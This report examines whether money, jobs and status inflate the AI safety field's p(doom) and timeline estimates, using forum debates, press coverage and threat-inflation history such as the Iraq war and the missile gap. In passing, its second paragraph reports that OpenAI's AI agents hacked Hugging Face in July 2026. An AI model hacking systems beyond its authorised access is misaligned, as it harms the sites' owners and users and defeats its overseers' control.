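# Career, Funding and Status Incentives in the AI Safety Field

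## The AI safety field and the charge that it profits from alarm

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, advocates, nonprofits and funders whose declared aim is to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some members work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their builders intend. Others test new systems for dangerous abilities, draft policy, or campaign for AI companies to slow down. Many members think AI could end human life, and many of them also earn a salary or build a reputation by working on that danger. Critics claim that money, jobs or standing make the field's estimates of risk or urgency higher than its evidence supports. This report calls that claim the inflation charge.

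Nonprofits are the field's most distinctive employers. Redwood Research, for example, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is better known for its warnings. Its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Universities and AI companies also employ people in the field. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and staff in such jobs are paid by the industry whose products worry them. The protest wing is small. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

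The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public.

### What p(doom) and timelines measure

Members of the field often express their worry as a number called p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term has no agreed exact definition, so two figures that look comparable may be estimates of different things.

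Hubinger said in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander gives no timeframe for that figure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also left OpenAI to found a nonprofit, spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. Because his estimate is conditional on human-level AI, someone who agreed with it and thought such AI had a 60% chance of arriving this century would put the risk from that route at 30% (0.5 × 0.6).

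A forecast's deadline and threshold for harm matter as much as its conditions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while a larger study estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. Part of the gap is real disagreement, and part must come from the first forecast's later deadline and milder outcome.

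A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will match or exceed humans at most important tasks, and a "short" timeline means they expect this soon. Forecasters often estimate instead when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, usually meaning a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. That milestone is also hard to pin down, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has lately dismissed AGI as an irrelevant marketing term, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. Any p(doom) with a deadline implies a timeline, since someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI within ten years above 10% must think it at least as likely that AI will become capable of causing it in that time. The charge that the field exaggerates therefore covers urgency as well as risk.

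### An argument about motives

The charge predates the publicity it received in 2026. In a forecasting tournament, generalist forecasters with strong track records had estimated a far lower risk of extinction from AI than specialists had. In July 2023, users of a discussion forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) discussed why. One user suggested that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts in the first place.

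Another user found the talk of incentives baffling and replied that anyone who wanted wealth and fame could find a thousand better strategies than AI safety research. The critic maintained that safety researchers' job security and social status depend entirely on the risk being high, and that this was surely a strong incentive to create the impression that it is.

Both may be right, because they are talking about different points in a career. Safety work is a poor route to riches, which suggests that few people entered the field for the money. But even a sincere recruit who gave up a better-paid job can acquire a stake in the risk being high, once they have a salary, colleagues and a public reputation that would all suffer if the danger turned out to be small. The size of that stake is a factual question, and a third user doubted that it was large, because people in these organisations have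 skills that other employers want and need not fear losing a safety job. This user thought it more reasonable to suspect them of being motivated by status.

A fourth objection was that the same kind of argument can be made about any group. AI developers gain profits and esteem when people think the risk is low, so the same reasoning could be used to argue that developers' estimates are too low. It could equally be used against people who study nuclear war or climate change, so it can't support a conclusion about a particular group without further evidence. A narrower complaint was that the tournament had recruited experts on AI more than AI safety workers, though the user who made it later became less sure.

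### The dispute of autumn 2026

For three years, mostly insiders argued about this. The general press began covering it in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger publicly agreed.

Critics on the American right responded by tracing donors. According to DataRepublican's partisan newsletter, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, influencers on X asked whether the warnings were a coordinated campaign, followed the money to nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI systems, and settled on effective altruism as the common thread. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, wrote that so-called doomers are "fabulous at getting truly massive funding", which he guessed was perhaps close to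 a billion dollars. The advocacy site Science and Culture brought that passage to a new audience in *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). Marcus did not treat the warnings as a fraud, and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he also defended Coxon against false stories about Coxon's career and politics.

Lennard (2026) made a different case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece for the left-leaning Intercept. She argued that the same people are likely to benefit from the AI boom and from investment in AI safety. That is the closest she comes to charging that the risk is inflated, and she gives no figures for it. Her main complaint, aimed mostly at chief executives, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, whatever the speakers believe. That complaint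 would stand even if every p(doom) estimate were accurate.

A writer in the British magazine Prospect asked why so few journalists had examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The writer attributed this to prestige, arguing that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations surpass ordinary understanding, that reporters defer to it, and that the men have perhaps come to believe it themselves. Grants and nonprofit salaries are not part of the argument.

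In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October, Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, observed that the same circles turn up among both the people developing AI and the people sounding the alarm. He grouped them as rationalists (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations. Marshall had voiced doubts about this community in September, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, while acknowledging that those doubts do not show AI to be safe. This overlap is consistent with groupthink, but it is equally what one would expect if people who took powerful AI seriously early on went on both to build it and to worry about it.

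Defenders of the field considered the charge a smear. In October, thezvi's *AI #189*, a newsletter sympathetic to the warnings, described a campaign of personal attacks on anyone linked to AI safety, mainly targeting effective altruism.

### A separate claim about companies

Much of the autumn's argument was instead about whether AI companies talk up danger for commercial gain. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction also serve as advertisements for the technology's power. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared the companies with the cigarette makers who agreed in 1953 to answer damaging science by calling for more research. He argued that the tobacco industry sowed doubt, whereas AI companies head off regulation by filling the debate with hypothetical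 future risks.

There are decent replies to this charge. Alexander pointed out that the companies' leaders were warning about superhuman AI before they had companies to promote; Altman did so in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi noted that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing.

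But these replies do little to answer the inflation charge. Alexander's best evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as worried, but several of the people he names now run nonprofits or campaign full-time, so they are the people the charge is about. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* distinguishes the two claims. It argues that public alarm is bad marketing for the companies, because it invites pauses and endangers share sales, but can be good marketing for the person who speaks out, leading to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. The essay adds that this does not invalidate the warnings.

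The two sets of incentives may even conflict. If Stan is right that the field's next wave of funding depends on AI companies' share sales, then alarm strong enough to hurt those sales would cost the field money.

### Four versions of the charge

"Inflated by incentives" can describe several different processes, and critics slide between them.

The crudest version of the charge is that people consciously exaggerate, announcing a 20% risk while privately believing it is 5%. Few critics who have looked closely allege this of the field as a whole. Even *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, calls most safety advocates sincere, though it accuses them of wanting to run the technology themselves. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times only that the warnings might be partly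 a marketing strategy for some people.

An honest researcher can still engage in motivated reasoning by checking reassuring arguments harder than alarming ones, because an alarming conclusion keeps the work important. Véliz holds that predictions are "wishful", meaning that desire influences them. But this does not show whether desire raises or lowers estimates of the risk, since nearly everyone also wants to survive, and that desire ought to lower them.

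Selection can produce high estimates in the field without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that among 1,000 informed people, 800 have a p(doom) of 2% and 200 have a p(doom) of 20%, for an average of 5.6%. Half of the worried people then take safety jobs, as do 20 of the others. The field now has 120 members with an average p(doom) of 17%, while the 880 people outside it average about 4%. An observer might blame salaries for this fourfold gap, although money changed nobody's estimate in this example. The outsiders' average is not a neutral baseline either, because it fell when the worried people left. One of the forum users suggested in 2023 that forecasters who thought the risk was high might already have gone into safety research.

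Finally, amplification may be selective, with reporters, donors and audiences passing on the highest of a wide range of estimates. Numbers also change as people repeat them. The Irish Times column opens with a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone before the next football World Cup, in 2030. That looks like Hubinger's figure with the deadline moved about six years earlier. Status may also play a part. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marshall treated p(doom) figures as a mark of insider identity and as numbers nobody has a basis for assigning. If he is right, members who decline to give a number, or give an unremarkable one, are less visible.

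### No benchmark to measure against

Calling an estimate inflated means claiming that it exceeds what the evidence supports, which nobody can observe. Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency they can count. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains how this method weakens as the cases become less alike. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might shift by a fifth depending on the dataset, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, and no reference class is clearly correct for human extinction by AI, so the analyst has to choose one by intuition.

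If nobody can calculate the right figure, confident low estimates are as doubtful as high ones, though sceptics often cite this uncertainty against the high ones. Nobody could show that an estimate of 10% is too high just by looking at it, and ignorance about a risk is no evidence that the risk is small. Véliz, for example, argues that predictions vary so widely because forecasters are clueless, yet still judges the lower figures to be probably closer to the truth.

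A belief is not false just because someone has a motive to hold it. It remains unclear how much the field's incentives distort its beliefs, if at all, and in which direction.

Tests of that distortion have to be indirect, but its four versions would leave different traces. If people are consciously exaggerating, their public statements should not match their private conduct, such as how they save, invest or plan for the future. If motivated reasoning is at work, a person's estimate should rise after the job or grant arrives. If selection is at work, estimates should be high before entry and change little afterwards. If amplification is at work, the typical member should give a lower estimate than the famous ones. Comparison with outsiders is of limited help because the obvious comparison groups have incentives too. AI developers profit from reassurance, and professional sceptics have audiences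 to keep.

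## How money, jobs and standing could raise a risk estimate

A researcher can skew an estimate without noticing. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, retells the story of a consultant who worked in the 1990s for a start-up with a new medical device. The company paid well, offered pleasant trips and never pressed for a result. About ten years after the work ended, the consultant reread the resulting cost-effectiveness study and found that nearly every choice of method and number leaned slightly towards the device. The consultant had felt objective at the time, and the peer reviewers had caught nothing because each choice was defensible.

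Small biases can change a p(doom) estimate a lot. To get one, some analysts multiply the probabilities of several steps, for instance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that it pursues goals nobody wanted, and that humans fail to stop it. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 70% give about 12% and six at 50% give under 2%. A critic could hardly object to any one of those inputs, because the analyst has no past record that would settle them, as Normal Tech argued about reference classes.

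Zhang, who worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, thought motivated reasoning does the most damage when people want a particular answer before they start looking, rarely find out whether they were right, and have little contact with outsiders they respect. Zhang judged that effective altruism met all three conditions, but admitted compiling the list in ten or twenty minutes and leaving out the movement's main defence, its habit of open argument.

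These conditions affect how easily a group's estimates could drift, but not in which direction. Estimates would drift upward only if something rewarded alarm more than reassurance. Critics and insiders have proposed several possible incentives, chiefly pay, attention, deference and uneven scrutiny.

### Pay that depends on the problem

The argument about pay is that staff at an AI safety nonprofit have a motive to check reassuring arguments harder than alarming ones. Their salaries come from donors who give because they think AI is dangerous. If the staff came to think the danger was small, they would owe it to the donors to say so, and the donors might then stop giving.

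*Motivation gaps*, an essay by a self-described critic of effective altruism, points out that the movement gives many of its most influential members their friends, partners and sense of identity as well as their jobs. These people may be unconsciously biased against the conclusion that "my heroes are foolish and all my friends should be fired".

In 2023, an insider who ran career-support programmes reported that careers in longtermist causes, including AI safety, paid very well by nonprofit standards, with early-career salaries sometimes within 30% of those in business. Only a handful of funders supported the work. The insider, who was sympathetic to longtermism, feared that people felt pushed into jobs that did not suit them. These conditions could also raise risk estimates if people who have taken a job like to believe it was worth taking. That is plausible, but the insider offered no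 evidence for it.

The pressure to give a high estimate is weak for people whose skills other employers want, as one forum user noted in 2023. A campaigner known for a single thesis has far more to lose. If pay distorts estimates, people with insecure jobs that depend on the risk should give higher figures than equally well-informed people whose jobs are safe. Academic tenure is the standard example of a safe job. *Motivation gaps* notes that a climatology professor who decided that climate change was false would still draw a salary, though grants and junior posts have no such protection.

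One donor seems to have tried to give Yudkowsky something like tenure. He has written that he received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, intended partly, as he understood it, to give him enough savings to speak or change his mind freely. He added that he had already changed his institute's direction twice. In 2001 he told a donor who was backing a straight race to build advanced AI that alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s he announced that alignment research would not finish in time. The first change put his funding at risk, which counts against the idea that money alone drove his views. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show what would happen if he became less worried.

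The timing of grants is a weak test of whether money raises risk estimates, because donors give more when AI advances quickly, and people who follow the evidence may also become more worried at such times. Money and estimates would then rise together even if neither affected the other. A better test would compare people at the same date, such as applicants who won a grant and those who narrowly missed it. A reader of the 2023 post wanted to see the p(doom) of safety researchers at AI companies compared with that of researchers at independent nonprofits. That would also be informative, although people choose employers partly because of what they already believe.

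### Attention, and the wish to stay consistent

The computer scientist Andrew Ng listed mostly business incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded. He wrote that some companies had pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, and that some entrepreneurs had used talk of danger to excite investors. He also saw a conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, because anyone who persuades lawmakers to impose such rules could then sell help in complying with them.

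Two of the incentives Ng describes apply equally to people with nothing to sell. Frightening statements are an easy way to get attention, and they let speakers present themselves as saviours. Ng said he had watched people begin with mild remarks about the dangers of AI, receive a little attention or praise, and grow more alarmist over time. In his account, commitment and consistency bias sets in after a few such steps, and people feel obliged to keep in line with what they have already said. Ng named nobody and compared no one's earlier statements with their later ones, so this is a hypothesis from an experienced observer who dislikes the conclusions in question.

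The wish to stay consistent doesn't by itself raise a risk estimate, since a professor who has told newspapers that talk of extinction is nonsense has just as much reason to stand by that claim. Any upward push has to come from the rewards, and only if alarm draws more attention than reassurance. The events of September 2026 suggest that it can. According to Axios, an online panic broke out after Coxon's resignation post, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. But one post can't show whether a person's statements grow more alarming as their audience grows. Testing that would require putting the statements in date order and comparing them with the size of the audience.

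Estimates driven by evidence would change differently over time, because someone whose beliefs follow the evidence can't expect in advance to become more worried. Anyone who did expect that should raise their estimate today. Suppose a forecaster with a p(doom) of 10% is waiting for the result of an experiment. There is a 20% chance of bad news, which would raise the estimate to 30%, and an 80% chance of good news, which would lower it to 5%. The expected estimate after the experiment is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, the same as before it.

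A long run of upward revisions to a risk estimate, with no downward ones, needs an explanation, but it may be an innocent one. AI has advanced very quickly, and the news may really have been bad several times in a row. Comparing the people who made the revisions with people who followed the same news but had no audience would help show whether the news or the incentives led to the revisions.

### Deference to leaders and funders

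Most people who work on AI safety can't work out a p(doom) from scratch, and a newcomer has good reason to start from the estimates of people who have thought about it for longer. But observers make a mistake when they count the newcomer's estimate as independent support for the original. If fifty people each adjust a leader's 10% by a point or two, their estimates provide little more evidence than the leader's alone.

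The 2023 post on careers described how status strengthens this habit. The movement's most influential funders and organisations gave the most prestige to AI safety and other longtermist work, and a career in it brought access to well-known thinkers, large donors and shared offices closed to outsiders. Agreeing with those people was easier than disagreeing and sometimes paid better.

Academics outside the field have observed some of the same things. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traced how ideas spread through the field via career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), it found that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that the community's thinking risks becoming too uniform. Deference would be easy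 in such a setting, but the ethnography did not measure whether this changed anyone's p(doom).

Funders can also influence results by deciding which questions people ask. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to watch for signs that humans are losing control of AI systems. It warns that AI safety philanthropists hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, which could shape what the body monitors and how it presents its findings. It still identifies them as the most natural source of the roughly $50 million it recommends raising over the first two or three years, as there were few other potential funders.

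Deference spreads whatever the leaders believe, including moderate views. If a large funder has a p(doom) of 5%, grantees who defer to it will move toward 5% as readily from 20% as from 1%. Estimates should therefore cluster around those of leading figures and move when those figures change their minds. Deference raises the field's average only if the leading figures hold high estimates or prefer to fund people who do, so anyone claiming that estimates are inflated also needs evidence about what funders reward.

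### Objections that meet harder questions

The same insider complained that people who agree with the prevailing view are challenged less than people who question it. Some of this difference is reasonable, because unusual claims deserve more scrutiny. But if a group checks every argument for low risk and accepts arguments for high risk unchecked, its remaining mistakes will mostly overstate the risk, even if each check was fair.

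Zhang proposed a way to detect motivated errors. Everyone makes errors, so errors alone aren't evidence of bias, but motivated ones should lean towards the conclusion the group wants, so careful outside checks should usually lower its figures. Zhang found a few cases that fitted. In 2018 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours claimed credit for changing several people's plans. When Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of them more detailed questions, a number gave the charity a significantly smaller role. An outside review also lowered the benefits claimed by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for the loss of the food supply, although the reviewer still thought the impact large and called the group unusually transparent.

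Those cases concern how much good an organisation does, and a charity can overstate its impact without overstating the danger it works on. Zhang later said that they showed some motivated reasoning in the movement but left open how common it was. By contrast, a commenter from Open Philanthropy reported that whenever they investigated an AI-related project that might deserve longtermist money, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. A grantmaker whose only aim was to justify spending on AI would not keep reaching that conclusion.

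Uneven scrutiny also affects people outside the field, because people worried about AI risk put more effort into arguing their case than sceptics do. *Motivation gaps* gives the hypothetical example of Emily, a school-leaver who reads about the risk of extinction from AI and tries to hear the other side. She finds full-time researchers, polished videos and a friendly local group making the case for concern. From sceptics she finds some angry articles, a mocking web forum and a search result that calls the idea bunk without saying why, so she concludes that they have no good arguments.

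Emily's mistake, according to the essay, is to ignore who has a reason to argue. Someone who thinks extinction is likely feels obliged to warn others and to raise money to do so. Someone who thinks it is very unlikely works on something else. The author estimated spending on AI safety at about half a billion dollars, with hundreds of full-time staff, and could think of almost no organisation devoted to scepticism about the risk. The field's separation from universities may add to the imbalance. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual institutions, safety researchers escaped academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

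The better-organised side can still be right. In the essay's example, the people who warned that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer were both more motivated and correct. The imbalance also does not always last. Scepticism about climate change became well organised once fossil-fuel companies had revenue to protect, and the author expected AI companies to fund sceptics if regulation seriously threatened their profits.

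### What each pressure predicts

The predictions below separate each pressure from estimates that simply follow the evidence.

| Pressure | If it raises estimates | If evidence drives estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A person's estimate rises after a job or grant begins; people in insecure safety jobs give higher figures than equally informed people in secure ones | Estimates follow news about AI, and funded and unfunded people move together |
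| Attention and consistency | A person's public statements grow more alarming as the audience grows, and rarely soften | Revisions go both ways over time and have no link to audience size |
| Deference | Estimates gather around high figures from leaders and funders, and shift when those people shift | People who have not heard the leaders' figures arrive at similar ones |
| Uneven scrutiny | Errors that outsiders find lean towards alarm, so corrections mostly lower the figure | Errors fall on both sides |

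The most common evidence in the debate is that people who work on AI safety have high risk estimates. The table leaves this out because every account predicts it, including selection alone.

### An argument that is easy to vary

One user objected to the talk of incentives in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a 2023 forum thread named after Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the forecasting tournament. The user called it "easy to vary", because the same argument could be made about any group, including AI developers. The user accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might explain part of the gap between specialists and generalists, but wanted further evidence.

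A later argument on the same forum followed almost the same pattern. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, had written a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One reader found the critique hard to take in good faith, given the company's business. Another replied that Yudkowsky's and Soares's salaries depended on the opposite conclusion, and asked why anyone would accuse only one side.

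A safety worker's high risk estimate is weak evidence that incentives shaped it, because people who are already worried also join the field. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of safety workers would have high estimates if incentives had shaped their views, and 90% would if they had joined because they were already worried. Meeting a safety worker with a high estimate then multiplies the odds in favour of incentives by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose that estimates would rise soon after a grant in 60% of cases if incentives were at work and in 20% if they were not. Observing such a rise would triple the odds. The charge that incentives raise estimates is harder to adjust to fit any evidence once its proponents specify whose estimates should change, when, and in which direction.

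The Mechanize dispute improved when people turned to questions that have answers, such as when someone first expressed a view, how much they stood to gain from it and what they could earn elsewhere. One of the founders pointed out that he had been publishing doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and conceded that he stood to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky did. Others debated whether the leaders of Yudkowsky's institute could earn as much elsewhere.

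"The field" is also too broad a category to share one set of incentives. A researcher who could double their salary at an AI company, an employee with shares in one, and an author whose readers expect alarm have conflicting interests. Some members face pressure to sound less worried than they are. The objection therefore applies to dismissing the field's estimates because of how its members are paid, but not to comparing particular people's stakes with what they went on to say.

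### Sincerity, and arguing from substance

Defenders often reply that safety researchers plainly mean what they say. Critics sometimes also divide people into believers and profiteers. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, sorted the people behind the AI panic into "Baptists", the naive believers, and "Bootleggers", the cynics who earn money from regulation (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The labels refer to American preachers and illegal liquor sellers, who both gained from bans on alcohol.

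A person can be both sincere and biased, as the medical consultant was, because motivated reasoning changes what people sincerely believe. Personal sacrifice is also weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because someone who turned down a large salary for safety work has an extra reason to believe that the cause was worth the sacrifice. A participant in the Mechanize argument made a similar point, that people will give up a lot to keep a coherent story about themselves.

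Money may not be the strongest incentive to raise a risk estimate. The Mechanize founder thought that people's social circles matter far more, and compared the debate with politics, where many billionaires support higher taxes. A billionaire who does so is unlikely to pay more as a result, because one voice rarely changes the law, but friends respond at once. If he is right, attention and deference deserve more study than the grants and salaries that some sceptics concentrate on.

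After listing these motives, Ng explained that he seldom uses such arguments because it is hard to guess why any particular person acts as they do. When he discusses a government policy, he prefers to talk about its likely effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He values knowing people's motives because it helps him empathise with them and predict what they will do, and he declared his own support for open source and the AI community. But he thinks arguments about the substance should matter most.

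His rule suits policy, where readers can examine the predicted effects. It is harder to apply to a bare p(doom), because a listener who hears only "10%" can examine nothing but the speaker, which makes the speaker's interests relevant. Setting out the steps behind the figure helps, since the listener can disagree with each one, but it may not be enough. The reviewers of the medical-device study could check each estimate and still missed the overall bias. To find it, they would have had to ask how the answer would change if every close call had gone the other way.

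## What security studies says about inflated threats

Political scientists have studied how whole countries miss bias in claims about threats, usually before a war or an arms race, and they call the process threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They acknowledge that many scholars, including some contributors to their book, find the definition imperfect. It is especially awkward to apply to p(doom), because there is no disinterested analysis to compare estimates against.

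Scholars also disagree about what causes threat inflation. Realists, who explain states' behavior by their need for security, blame uncertainty. In their view, leaders can't know an adversary's intentions, so they prepare for the worst, and what looks like inflation in hindsight was often a reasonable dispute about probabilities. Psychologists point to biases such as motivated reasoning. A third group looks at domestic politics, where officials, agencies and lobbies gain votes, funding or career advancement from a frightening threat. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, ask why a society comes to see some dangers as obvious.

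The charge that the AI safety field inflates threats mostly resembles the domestic politics explanation of threat inflation, but critics also have to rule out the realist explanation. Someone who takes extensive precautions against a 5% chance of disaster can look to others like someone who thinks disaster is likely.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a more usable test than the general definition. He counts a claim as inflated, and not merely cautious, if it shows any of four signs:

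- It goes beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- The people making it assume the worst on many factual questions that have little to do with each other.
- They hold reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence.
- They reason in a circle.

Kaufmann found all four in the George W. Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003. For instance, officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

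### How the case for the Iraq war survived debate

In theory, open debate protects democracies from inflated threat claims because critics expose the weak ones. Kaufmann argued that this protection failed in 2002 and 2003, even though the information needed to refute nearly all the claims already existed, some of it outside the government. He named five conditions that made the failure possible.

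Before 2002, Americans had argued about whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression against its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. The administration first shifted the debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans directly, which few people had thought about. Kaufmann took this mechanism from the theory of voting. A faction that keeps losing on one issue can win by making a second issue dominant, if the second issue splits its opponents. For example, the American party of commerce, under its various names, won only two of fifteen presidential elections between 1800 and 1856. Its successor, the Republican Party, took power in 1860 once slavery had divided the Democrats.

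The White House also controlled the intelligence. In October 2002 it released part of a secret estimate on Iraq's weapons and held back forty caveats and dissents. Meanwhile, the government was paying an exile group for information from defectors, although the group stood to gain from Saddam's fall. At least two of the main claims about Iraqi weapons came from defectors.

Kaufmann's third condition was the presidency's authority. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over international weapons inspectors by 52% to 36%. The fourth was weak opposition. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or his supposed nuclear programme. In a study of two weeks of television news, only 4% of the 393 quoted sources were Americans expressing doubt. The last condition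 was the fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Kaufmann could not say whether the war would have been impossible without it.

Support for an invasion of Iraq rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003. A year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, though none had been found. Kaufmann's explanation was controversial, and he debated a rival account with Krebs, another political scientist, in *Selling the Market Short* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005).

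### The missile gap

The declassified record of the late-1950s missile gap is more complicated than the story many people remember, in which the US military and ambitious politicians invented a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The record includes a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz, preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and they later lowered that estimate too. The 1960 projection was therefore at least five times too high, and perhaps twenty.

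Several groups had an interest in a high estimate of Soviet forces. The Air Force ran the bombers and the land-based long-range missiles, so it could use a large Soviet force to argue for its own expansion. Its representative on the board that approved the estimates often dissented with a higher number, while the Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often dissented with a lower one. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the governing party in the 1960 presidential campaign. Because the agencies shared all their evidence, the dissents come close to the comparison that critics of the AI safety field would like to make, between people with the same information and different interests. The estimates differed in the direction each service's interests would suggest, although the services may also have differed in expertise.

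Those interests explain the dissents better than they explain the main error. The agreed estimate, issued by the CIA's director, was lower than the Air Force's but still far too high. Stoertz blamed a lack of evidence. American analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests, but they could not search a country that size for launch sites. They assumed a large and steady build-up because the Soviets seemed capable of one and had every reason to want one. But the Soviets had apparently decided in 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

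In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, separated what his analysts knew from what they were guessing. He thought they were on reasonably firm ground about the missiles' range and accuracy. The evidence on how many existed was so poor that he would have preferred to "pass over it completely and not make estimates with respect to numbers", but he gave numbers anyway because the weapon was too important to ignore. People who state a p(doom) often face the same choice, and the importance of a question doesn't improve the evidence on it.

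The estimators also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for launch sites did not show that there were none. That was sound while they could see so little. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thought a large Soviet force as likely as a small one, and that searchers would miss a large force 80% of the time. Finding nothing should lower the analyst's probability of a large force only from 50% to about 44%. If better cameras cut the chance of missing it to 10%, finding nothing should lower the probability to about 9%. An estimate can therefore stay wrong for years and then fall sharply when searches improve.

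Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits photographs from the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with resolving the missile gap, and the CIA (1975) also credits human sources and intercepted communications. Questioning the Air Force's motives would not have produced the correct missile count, although it might have made people more careful with the wrong one.

The claim that the missile gap was an honest mistake comes largely from the CIA, which made the mistake. In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the agency calls its estimates reasonable although erroneous. Some evidence supports that judgement, since the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959 and the formal dissents went in both directions. But David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, explains that most of the record of early American monitoring of Soviet missiles is still secret, so historians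 can't check the whole story. Based on the public record, the missile gap looks like a sincere error that interested parties amplified, rather than a lie.

### From weapons to technology

Brito and Watkins (2011), researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, applied the idea of threat inflation to computer security. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, they argued that American officials were warning of catastrophic cyberattacks without evidence the public could verify. One influential report noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared such probes to trying a doorknob to see if it is locked. Several news stories blamed hackers for a blackout in Brazil that investigators had traced to sooty insulators.

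They also described a "cyber-industrial complex", adapting President Eisenhower's phrase about the arms industry. Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency who had become a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, warned in the Washington Post that the country was losing a cyberwar. Spending on such a threat brings a few firms a lot of money and costs each taxpayer very little, so the firms lobby for it and taxpayers don't notice.

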